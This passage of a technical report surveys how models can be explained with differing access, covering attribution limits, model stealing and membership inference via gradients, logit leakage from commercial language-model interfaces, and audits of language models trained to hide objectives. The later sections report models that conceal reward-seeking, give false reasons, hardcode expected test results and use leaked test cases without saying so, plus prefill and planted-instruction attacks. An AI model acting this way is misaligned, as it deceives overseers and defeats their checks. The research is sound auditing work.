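Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to rank tools, because it shows that a particular failure can happen but not how often it happens.

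### A limit that gradients do not remove

Even exact attributions can fail to answer some questions people use them for. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers questions about how a model behaves near one input. For instance, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score, or a doctor whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the prediction.

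The theorem applies to tools whose attributions are complete and linear. Attributions are complete if they add up to the change in score from the baseline. They are linear if, when the score is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

A model with one input, t, is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be t = 0 and compare two possible models:

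- Model A has the score S = t.
- Model B has the score S = min(3t, 1 − t), which rises until t = 0.25 and then falls.

Both models score 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at t = 0.5, so completeness requires the attribution to be 0.5 in both. But a small increase in t from 0.5 raises the score in model A and lowers it in model B. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell which model they have.

Suppose this person answers "it rises" with probability P whenever the attribution is 0.5. They will be right about model A with probability P and about model B with probability 1 − P, and these add up to 1 whatever P is. The theorem extends this result to models with many inputs:

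chance of a right answer in the worst rising case + chance in the worst falling case ≤ 1.

Random guessing already achieves a total of 1. The same limit holds for other pairs of behaviours, such as a score that responds to an input and one that does not.

The proof relies on the fact that a model can behave one way near the input and another way further away. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any chosen attribution, some model has both. This requires a class of models rich enough to contain such combinations, and a baseline that lies at least partly outside the small range around the input. Neural networks usually meet the first condition, and a black image or a set of training examples usually meets the second.

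An attribution of zero is no more reliable. At t = 1, model B's score is 0, the same as at the baseline, so the attribution is 0, but reducing t slightly would raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise Liu and colleagues for concluding from Shapley values near zero that a rule about who could join a clinical trial had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. That conclusion also requires checking what happens when the rule changes.

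The theorem concerns the worst case, so trained networks might be easier to explain. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing at identifying whether increasing a feature would raise the score, and whether the score was sensitive to the feature. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images every tool was about as good as guessing. The image tests used single pixels, though, and a user is more likely to care about a whole object or region.

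In both models above, 0.5 is the correct amount of credit for the rise from the baseline, so the theorem doesn't show that the attributions are wrong. The mistake is to treat that amount as a prediction about a small change. The theorem applies to both black-box and grey-box tools, since it covers SHAP, which can work from scores alone, and Integrated Gradients, which needs the gradient.

The raw gradient answers the question for very small changes: at t = 0.5, it is 1 in model A and −1 in model B. Two queries would also answer it, since at t = 0.6 model A scores 0.6 and model B scores 0.4. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then querying the model many times, which can work better than more complicated attribution tools.

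### Reliability and direct tests

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue that black-box explanations are often unreliable, which is part of their case for giving auditors more access. Slack and colleagues support this claim with tests of LIME and SHAP, which showed that an owner could hide a model's use of race by detecting the records the tools had altered. RISE and LIME also failed on brain scans, which shows how much an explanation can depend on the choice of masks. But Anders and colleagues misled gradient-based tools with disguised models, so gradients are not a reliable safeguard either.

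More access cannot make the best available explanation worse, even though a particular white-box tool may do worse than ReX. A person with the whole model can run tools of all three kinds, check whether they agree and change the model's activations to test an idea, whereas someone with only query access is limited to black-box tools.

The argument for output-based tests is that they show what the model does with an altered input. A heat map computed from gradients or activations only suggests which pixels matter, and someone still has to check whether they do. But the result of a query may not hold for ordinary photographs, because masked images are unusual.

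The two kinds of evidence can also be combined. Selvaraju and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses. Grad-CAM suggested what the fault was, and the classifier's lower accuracy on balanced photographs showed that the fault affected its predictions. Anyone with query access could have measured that accuracy.

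## Why owners of proprietary models withhold gradients

The image classifiers that Google and Amazon sell return labels and scores, but no gradients. Google Cloud's documentation for its Vision service lists separate response fields for labels, objects, faces, landmarks, logos and text. In older Google Cloud client documentation, each label has a score from 0 to 1. Amazon's Rekognition also scores each label. In an example from AWS's *Rekognition / Client / detect_labels*, one photograph gets the labels "plant" and "tulip", both with a confidence of 99.0562, so the scores don't have to add up to 100. According to AWS, Rekognition also returns broader categories, alternative names and, for common objects, a box showing where the object is.

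A customer can therefore run RISE or LIME on these services, but can use Integrated Gradients only by estimating the gradient from queries. Some of the scores RISE needs may be missing, because Amazon leaves out labels below a minimum confidence that customers can set. If a mask hides most of the tulip, the response may not include a score for "tulip".

Companies may keep a model secret because it has competitive value, because people could game it, or because it may leak sensitive information about its training data (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, 2018).

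### Copying a model from its gradients

The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights. One gradient, taken at any input, is therefore enough to copy them all, and one score then gives the model's constant term. Many simple classifiers convert a weighted sum z into a probability, S = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This hardly protects the owner, because

weights = gradient / (S × (1 − S)).

Milli and colleagues point out that one gradient and one score are enough to copy a linear classifier for MNIST digits, which have 784 input values. Copying it from outputs alone takes 784 queries.

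Two gradients are enough to copy the three-input model, S = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2a − b), if the copier knows the model has a single internal unit. At a = b = 0.2 and c = 1, the score is 0.6 and the gradient is (2, 1, 0), so S = 2a + b near that point. At a = b = c = 1, the score is 1 and the gradient is (0, 0, 0), so S = 1 near that point. The two pieces meet where 2a + b = 1, so the copy is S = min(1, 2a + b), which is equivalent to the original formula.

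Milli and colleagues proved a more general result for two-layer ReLU networks. Such a network has one layer of h internal units, each of which replaces negative totals with zero, followed by a weighted sum:

S = Σ w_i × max(0, A_i · x), with the sum running over i = 1, …, h.

Here x is the list of d inputs and A_i is the list of d weights that unit i applies to them. If each gradient query returns both the score and the gradient, a copier can, with high probability, recover a network that gives the same output for every input using on the order of h log h queries. This number does not depend on d. With outputs alone, the copier needs on the order of dh queries.

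A network with d inputs and h internal units has dh + h weights. Each gradient supplies d numbers and each score supplies one, so someone copying the network needs at least about h gradients or dh scores. For a network with 784 inputs and 100 internal units, h log h is about 460 and dh is 78,400, ignoring constant factors.

The theorem assumes that the copier can get exact gradients at any input they choose. It also requires that no unit's list of weights be a linear combination of the other units' lists, which rules out networks with more internal units than inputs. It covers only two-layer networks, and commercial image classifiers usually have many more layers.

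Milli and colleagues tested deeper networks by training copies to match either the original's outputs alone or its outputs and gradients together. They then measured each copy's accuracy on 10,000 new images. For small CNNs, the results were:

| Images that the original classified | Inputs that the copier sent | Copy trained with gradients | Copy trained on outputs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Real images | 95% accuracy after 10 queries | 95% accuracy after 1,000 queries |
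| CIFAR10 photographs | Real images | The original's accuracy after 100 queries | The original's accuracy after 10,000 queries |
| MNIST digits | Random noise | 84% accuracy after 10 queries | 71% accuracy after 10,000 queries |
| CIFAR10 photographs | Random noise | 50% accuracy after 10 queries | 11% accuracy after 10,000 queries |

CIFAR10 has ten classes, so 11% is barely better than guessing. The random-noise tests represent a copier who has no suitable photographs to send.

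With real images, gradients cut the queries needed to reach 75% accuracy by a factor of about ten when copying the larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, compared with at least 100 for the small CNNs. Someone copying a model may also not know its architecture, and gradients helped very little when the researchers used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11. Owners therefore have a very strong reason to withhold gradients for simple models, and a weaker one for the large networks that usually classify photographs.

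Later research has confirmed the risk. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, including 13 on copying models. One method, MEGEX, copies a classifier without any real images. On CIFAR10 it reached 81% accuracy with 2.5 million gradient queries, while a comparable method that used only outputs took 20 million. Oksuz and colleagues note that both numbers are large, so the result does not mean that every service that returned gradients would be easy to copy.

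It is less clear whether processing the gradient protects a model. Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between raw gradients and SmoothGrad, but MEGEX benefited less from SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on CIFAR10 than on two other image collections. Coarser explanations can also help someone copy a model. Oksuz and colleagues report that an attack that used LIME and SHAP to choose its queries closely copied a simple medical classifier with 100 queries. They also report that the attack did not work with pixel-level explanations of images, which were not informative enough.

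### Revealing who was in the training data

An owner may also want to protect the people whose records trained the model. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the training set. If the training set contained only patients with a particular disease, a positive answer would reveal a diagnosis.

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) found that the size of a gradient can help reveal whether a record was in the training data. Training tends to make a model confident about the records it has seen, and a confident score changes little when the input changes slightly. In the simple probability model above, the gradient is S × (1 − S) times the weights. S × (1 − S) is 0.0099 when S is 0.99 and 0.24 when S is 0.6, so the gradient is about 24 times as large for the less certain output.

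The attack calculated the variance of the gradient's entries and classified a record as part of the training set if the variance was below a threshold. Half the records in each test were from the training set, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data | Model's accuracy on training records | Model's accuracy on new records | Did the gradient help identify training records? |
|---|---|---|---|
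| Shoppers' purchases | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Hospital stays in Texas | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 97% | 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 53% | No |
| Hospital records of diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census records | 85% | 85% | No |

The last two models did about as well on new records as on their training records, so an attack had little difference to detect. On the photographs, the gradient's variance differed so much from image to image that it was a poor indicator of membership. Integrated Gradients and LRP also leaked information about the purchases and hospital stays, though somewhat less than the plain gradient. The attack did no better than guessing when it used SmoothGrad.

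Where attacks based on the model's errors succeeded, attacks that used only its predicted probabilities did nearly as well, and combining several kinds of information worked no better than using the best one. A service that already returns every class probability may therefore add little to the risk of leaking information by also returning gradients, while a service that returns only labels would add more by doing so.

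Attacks on image classifiers have improved since then. Oksuz and colleagues describe one that uses explanations to choose which pixels to alter, then measures how the model's confidence falls. On CIFAR-100, it identified 2.2% to 3.7% of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. A version without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so the explanations account for only part of the improvement. *TIER* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce such leaks, describes an attack of this kind as the state of the art.

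Some explanations can also expose the input itself. In a linear model, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give input i an attribution of

weight_i × (input_i − baseline_i).

Anyone who knows a linear model's weights and baseline can work out another person's inputs from their attributions. If feature a has a weight of 2, a baseline of 0 and an attribution of 0.4, its value must be 0.2. The model's raw gradient does not reveal anyone's inputs, because it is the same for everyone.

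Access to gradients also makes it easier to find inputs that cause a model to make errors.

### Engineering and commercial reasons

Some owners have no backward pass ready to offer, because the software that serves a model to customers often runs a compiled or compressed version without the parts used only for training. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) note in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that large production models typically store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits. If the software also rounds activations, the score changes in small steps and has no useful gradient. The owner could run the backward pass on the uncompressed original, but the explanation would then describe a slightly different model from the one customers use.

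Backward passes also raise the owner's computing and memory costs, and the gradients sent back are much larger than scores. At four bytes per number, a gradient for a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph takes up about 600 kilobytes, and the 50 gradients for Integrated Gradients take up about 30 megabytes.

These costs help explain why a service doesn't offer gradients by default. They are a weak reason to refuse a customer who is willing to pay, since the owner already ran a great many backward passes to train the model.

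Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) write in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that providers of large language models restrict access to protect trade secrets. Carlini and colleagues quote OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which cites "the competitive landscape" and "safety implications" as reasons for omitting the model's size, architecture and training method. Those statements do not mention gradients, but the same reasoning applies wherever a gradient would reveal weights.

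Trade-secret law generally protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lender that returned the gradient of a linear credit model to every applicant would be publishing the model's weights, and would find it hard to claim them as a trade secret afterwards.

A hospital that buys a diagnostic system as a closed product cannot share the model's gradients, because the manufacturer never provided them. The manufacturer may want to protect both its product and the patients whose data trained it. Shokri and colleagues' results on hospital stays support the concern for patients when the training data are tables of records. They are weaker evidence for scans, since the same attack failed on photographs.

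### What output probabilities revealed

Providers of language models have found that ordinary outputs can reveal details of a model's design. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) by scoring every token in its vocabulary. The last layer calculates these scores from a much shorter list of activations, whose length is the model's width.

This leaves a pattern in the outputs. Suppose a model has two activations, p and q, and a vocabulary of three tokens with scores p, q and p + q. For every prompt, the third score is the sum of the other two. Someone who collects enough lists of scores can find that only two of the three vary independently, and so learn the model's width without seeing its activations.

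Carlini and colleagues used this fact on five OpenAI models. The interface returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but a setting called logit bias let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers combined the two features to recover complete lists of scores and calculate each model's width. For two models, they also recovered the weights of the last layer, apart from an unknown mixing of the activations.

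| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096.

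Carlini and colleagues had copied only a small part of these models. They saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. They also explain that existing methods for copying whole networks do not work on production language models because these models are far larger than any network copied this way, contain components the methods cannot handle, take words instead of adjustable numbers as input, and return scores with limited precision.

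OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the probabilities it returned. A user in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* dated this change to 3 March. OpenAI still offers the setting on supported models.

The change made the attack more expensive but did not prevent it. Carlini and colleagues showed that someone could still recover the scores by adjusting the bias and watching which token came first. Their most precise method of this kind took 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times as many as the original attack. Probabilities still reveal smaller details too. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used the logarithms of 20 token probabilities from a single request to identify the number format in which a model calculates its scores.

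### Whether withholding gradients is enough

Withholding gradients does not prevent copying. Milli and colleagues showed that a copier can estimate each gradient from the model's outputs, which multiplies the number of queries by about the number of inputs. That increase may be prohibitive for a photo classifier but is a minor inconvenience for a credit model with 20 inputs.

Other explanations can disclose almost as much as gradients. In the three-input model, a single counterfactual reveals the 2:1 ratio between the weights of a and b, even if the service otherwise returns only labels. Oksuz and colleagues report that copiers have used counterfactuals to match about 93% of a model's decisions on census records after 1,000 queries, and to recover some decision trees exactly. If an owner already offers counterfactuals for a simple model, the risk of copying is therefore little reason to withhold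 gradients.

Oksuz and colleagues propose measuring the extra risk from an explanation as

extra risk = attack's success with the explanation − attack's success without it,

with the attacker's knowledge, method and number of queries held fixed. This is a sensible standard for deciding about gradients too, because it does not blame them for leaks that the scores already cause. Few studies meet it, since new attacks often change the method and the explanation at the same time.

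Owners could also reduce the risk of copying by limiting queries or adding noise. A limit of a few thousand queries would stop MEGEX, which needs millions, but it would not protect a linear model, because a single gradient reveals its weights. Someone copying a model can also get around a limit by spreading queries over several accounts.

The evidence on adding noise to explanations as a defence is mixed. In one set of tests that Oksuz and colleagues describe, altering the explanations changed the accuracy of copied models by at most 0.65 percentage points. The defences in *DeepLeak* (2026), which include clipping, masking and adding noise to explanations, worked better against membership inference. They reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95% and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average.

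Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model during training, gives people in the training set a formal privacy guarantee. It does not stop anyone from copying the model, and it can make the model and its explanations less accurate. An owner therefore has to choose a defence for a particular risk.

The main objection to secrecy is that it also hides faults. Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers may want to leave the language-model leak open because it lets outsiders check which model a service is running and detect unannounced updates. Carlini and colleagues treat the same leak mainly as a weakness to fix. The leak can help competitors as well as auditors, so an owner who closes it blocks both.

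In simple models, the numbers an owner wants to keep secret can be the same ones that reveal a fault. The discriminatory loan model of Anders and colleagues had a gradient of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. Those two numbers would give a competitor the lender's formula and a rejected applicant evidence of discrimination. No processing can hide the formula and still show the full evidence, so the lender would have to control who sees the numbers. Even then, an auditor would have to guard against a disguised model.

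## Explaining language models that are reached only through an interface

Most people use the leading language models through an interface that takes and returns text, while the model runs on its owner's servers. Outside assessors often have the same limited access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. White-box, grey-box and black-box tools all exist for language models, but they must handle input made of words and output that is not chosen from a fixed list of classes.

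### Tokens, embeddings and log-probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens. Dobriban's example is "encoded", which might consist of the tokens "en", "code" and "d". The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The later layers work only with these numbers.

A language model is harder to study from outside than an image classifier, whose gradient a user can estimate from queries. Words cannot change by small amounts (no token lies 1% of the way from "not" to "never"), so the output has no gradient with respect to a word. The numbers in a word's embedding can change slightly, and a backward pass can return a gradient for them. But a user whose interface accepts only text cannot make small changes to an embedding, and so cannot estimate that gradient with any number of queries.

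A tool also needs a score, usually the probability that the model would produce a particular text after a given prompt. Language models generate one token at a time, so this probability is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. Interfaces report the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, which are added instead of multiplied. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its log-probability is −0.11 − 0.22 − 0.69 = −1.02, which corresponds to a probability of 0.36.

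### What the commercial interfaces return

According to OpenAI's reference pages, developers can request log-probabilities along with a model's messages. In practice, support depends on the model and the settings. In the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer got log-probabilities from those models with reasoning switched off, but received an empty list after also asking for output in a fixed format. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a request for the 20 most likely tokens at each position worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4-mini. OpenAI can also return a model's reasoning tokens in encrypted form, which developers can send back to continue a conversation but cannot read.

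Google introduced log-probabilities for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. They cover the chosen token and its top alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). Newer models have lost the feature. In the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer describes using it with preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until they received an error that these models did not support it. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, got no log-probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. Google's newer Interactions interface also lacks the settings for requesting them, according to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

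Anthropic's interface for its Claude models returned text without log-probabilities in 2025. None of the three companies offers customers gradients or activations.

Most of these details come from developers' reports about models older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and they show that access can change with little notice. Anyone planning to use a tool that needs log-probabilities should first send a test request using the exact model and settings they intend to use.

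### Which tools fit which access

| What the user can obtain | Examples of tools | What the tools explain |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, and the ability to change them | Feature dictionaries, activation patching, attribution graphs | Steps inside the model |
| Gradient at the embeddings | Integrated Gradients | The effect of each token in the prompt |
| Log-probabilities | ContextCite | The effect of each sentence in the prompt |
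| Text alone | TokenSHAP, MExGen, asking the model for its reasons | The effect of words or sentences, or the model's own account |

Researchers often use white-box tools to look for the intermediate steps that led to a language model's answer, as well as the parts of the input that mattered. A feature dictionary, or sparse autoencoder, is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to later features and to the output.

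Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". If an activation copied from a run on "The capital of France is" changes the answer to "Paris", that activation probably carries information about the country. Like Recipro-CAM for images, patching requires both reading and changing activations.

Integrated Gradients needs only the gradient at the embeddings. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, use it to find the tokens that make a model favour one answer over another. Their score is

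log-probability of the preferred answer − log-probability of the other answer.

The tool computes an attribution for each number in a token's embedding and adds them up. Suppose a token's embedding is (0.4, −0.2), the baseline is (0, 0) and the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the embedding is (1.5, 0.5). The two numbers get attributions of 0.6 and −0.1, so the token gets 0.5. Most points on the path are embeddings that no text could produce, so the attributions depend partly on how the model responds to inputs it never receives in use.

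Nguyen and colleagues use 5 to 20 points on the path, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest. That may be enough for their purpose, since they need only the top three tokens in their tests on language models. Removing the tokens with the most negative attributions made two models favour the preferred answer more strongly on a collection of questions about common misconceptions.

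### ContextCite

People often give a language model a long document and ask a question about it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, wanted to identify the sentences that led the model to make a particular statement in its answer. Their tool works as follows:

1. Split the document into sentences and choose a statement to explain.
2. Make 32 shortened copies of the document, leaving out each sentence with a probability of one half.
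3. Run the model on each copy and record p, the probability that it would produce the original statement.
4. Convert each p to ln(p / (1 − p)). This quantity has no upper or lower limit, so it suits a weighted sum better than a probability does.
5. Fit a weighted sum that predicts these values from which sentences are present. The fitting method, Lasso, penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.
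6. Use each sentence's weight as its attribution.

This method is close to LIME, except that it weights every shortened copy equally. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried KernelSHAP's weights, but the sentences identified that way were less influential, especially when there were few copies.

Thirty-two runs are enough, although RISE needs thousands of queries for one photograph, because most statements depend on only a handful of sentences. In one example, two of the 98 sentences in a document about Antarctica were mainly responsible for the answer. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. Explaining an answer still takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it, but the runs can take place in parallel, and the same runs can be used to explain every statement in the answer.

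Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on news summaries and two collections of questions. They removed the sentences with the highest attributions and measured how far the log-probability of the statement fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative they tried, including the size of the gradient at the embeddings, attention weights and removing one sentence at a time. Attention weights did nearly as well on Llama but poorly on Phi. Like judging ReX by the size of its explanations, this test measures something close to what the tool fits. But most users would also want to know whether the answer depends on these sentences, and the test measures that.

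ContextCite can reveal causes that nobody was looking for. In one test, a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, contained a hidden string of characters meant to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. The model refused, but ContextCite gave the highest attribution to a sentence about a war protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused without the hidden string. In other tests with planted instructions, ContextCite usually ranked the planted text first.

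ContextCite handles repetition poorly. Suppose five sentences state the same fact and any one of them is enough for a score of 1. A random copy leaves out all five only once in 32 times on average, and an equal-weight fit to every possible copy gives each sentence a slope of just 1/16. ContextCite's weights could then make it look as if the answer hardly depends on the document. Users can check for this by setting aside a few shortened copies and testing whether the weighted sum predicts their scores.

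Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", removing the second sentence makes "he" refer to John. If the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the method may not attribute the second statement to any source, because it follows from the first.

ContextCite is harder to use through a commercial interface than the table suggests. It needs the probability of the original statement after every change to the document, but the OpenAI and Google interfaces report log-probabilities for the tokens the model has just generated, plus a few alternatives. A one-token answer such as "yes" will usually be among those tokens. The probability of a long sentence is much harder to obtain, because the model may start its new answer with different words.

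Later tools reduce the computation needed, and they differ in the access they require. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes a faster way to remove one source at a time, in which a smaller proxy model can do part of the computation with some loss of accuracy. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) starts from the same kind of weighted sum but estimates its values from the model's attention weights, so it needs access to the model's internals.

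### When the interface returns only text

TokenSHAP and MExGen, both from 2024, remove parts of a prompt and compare the new answer with the original. They can measure how similar the two texts are instead of using a probability. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values for tokens, while MExGen can start with whole sentences and then divide the important ones into smaller parts.

The choice of similarity measure affects the explanation. "The loan was approved" and "The loan was not approved" share most of their words but have opposite meanings, so a measure based on shared words would miss the effect of whatever changed the output from one to the other.

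Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. For a yes-or-no question, a tool can estimate the probability of each answer by repeating the query and counting the results. With 100 repetitions, an estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of five percentage points. If the interface returns the answer's log-probability, one query can replace a hundred or more.

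In *SMA*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) use a text-only method to find out whether an answer came from the model's training or from documents that a search system added to the prompt. They mask words, replace them with synonyms or alter their characters, then fit a weighted sum to the results of many such changes. They also compare the model's behaviour with the search system on and off, though only some commercial services let users switch it off.

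### Asking the model for its reasons

The black-box method that needs the fewest queries is to ask the model why it gave an answer, which takes only one. Anyone can read the resulting explanation, but it is faithful only if it describes what determined the answer, and the model can generate a plausible reason that played no part. A model's citations have the same weakness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a cited passage may support a statement without having caused the model to generate it.

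Models sometimes leave out information they used. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models exploited information they had received by accident, such as leaked test cases for a programming problem, without disclosing it. Cywiński and colleagues also successfully trained a model to give advice suited to a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender.

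In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much an investigator loses by trusting a model's false reasons. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, to make yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a car. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the copies also learned to state their true rule, a third learned to state a false one based on other facts, and the rest were not trained to give reasons.

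A separate language model then saw ten decisions, tried to work out the rule, and was tested on its predictions for other cases. With the decisions alone, its accuracy was 73.0% for the truthful copies and 75.0% for the misleading ones. Adding the reasons that each copy gave raised accuracy to 81.8% for the truthful copies and lowered it slightly, to 73.1%, for the misleading ones. The experiment cannot show how often ordinary models give false reasons, because the researchers trained the misleading copies to give them.

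### What investigators found with different access

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to seek high ratings by exploiting errors in the system that rated its answers, and to conceal this. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. This is evidence for giving investigators more access, but the successful teams had both the internals and the training data, so the result does not show how much the internals contributed.

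In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the search many times. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one other tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

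With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box and used a helper model to write many varied prompts. They worked by:

- having the model continue plain text outside the chat format (58.0%);
- having it write the user's next message (53.2%);
- supplying the opening words of its answer (51.6%).

Tools that read or changed activations helped or hurt depending on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by about four percentage points on the versions trained most strongly against confessing.

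The investigator often failed to use helpful evidence. One model wrote programs that cheated on impossible tasks by including the expected test results. A feature dictionary revealed features related to programming-contest problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, features about government regulation led it to the right behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone and 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools.

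Cywiński and colleagues got a similar result when smaller models were used to guess secrets that larger ones had been trained to conceal. Supplying the opening words of an answer, such as "My secret is:", revealed the secret more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. White-box tools also helped, but less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain it.

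These black-box tools need more access than an ordinary chat window gives. They have the model complete a user's message, which Cywiński and colleagues describe as a non-standard form of access. A commercial interface may not allow this, so a customer with normal access would probably do worse than these figures suggest.

Zhong and colleagues found that gradients gave a modest advantage. They call every tool that uses the inside of the model "white-box", so the table sorts their tools by the definitions used here. It shows the investigator's accuracy in percent:

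| Information added to the ten decisions | Kind of tool | Copies that gave true reasons | Copies with no training in reasons | Copies that gave false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | Black-box | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Gradient at the embeddings | Grey-box | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| RelP, a method that uses rules from LRP | White-box | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
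| Feature dictionary | White-box | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Attribution graph | White-box | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

The gradient and RelP helped because their attributions depended largely on whether the rule used a fact. The logit lens, another white-box tool, shows what an intermediate layer would predict as the next token. Its values depended mostly on which fact was involved, whether or not the rule used it, and it improved accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

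A simple program that used only the ten decisions also did well, with accuracies of 76.3%, 77.1% and 78.5%. It searched for rules of the right form, and a real investigator would seldom know that form in advance. Still, a good assumption about the model helped about as much here as access to its gradient.

### Studying open models in place of closed ones

Researchers can run every kind of tool on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

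The delay is often longer for white-box research, because a feature dictionary works only for the model it was built for. Zhong and colleagues chose Gemma-2-2B partly because it already had dictionaries and software for attribution graphs, and Cywiński and colleagues also used only models with published dictionaries. Both groups therefore worked with models from 2024.

The hidden behaviours in these experiments may also be unusually easy to find with white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of its activations, whereas a fault that develops over a long training process may be more spread out. In an early version of their experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained some models almost entirely on material about the secret, which made white-box tools unrealistically effective on one of them until the researchers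 added unrelated conversations.

A finding from an open model can suggest what to look for in a closed one, but it cannot explain a particular answer from the closed model. Suppose an attribution graph shows that an open model's medical advice depends on the patient's sex even when it should not. An outsider can send a closed model pairs of prompts that differ only in the patient's sex and compare the answers. If the advice changes, the closed model has the same fault, though different internal steps may cause it.

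## Giving access without handing over the model

A gradient-based or layer-based explanation tool has to run on the model itself, but the person who wants the explanation does not need a copy of the weights. The owner can run the tool and return the result, or let an outsider run it under controls that keep the weights secret.

### The owner computes the explanation

In the simplest arrangement, a customer sends a photograph, and the model's owner runs Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients privately and returns a label and a heat map. US lenders do something similar when they give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, as the law requires, though those reasons need not come from an explanation tool.

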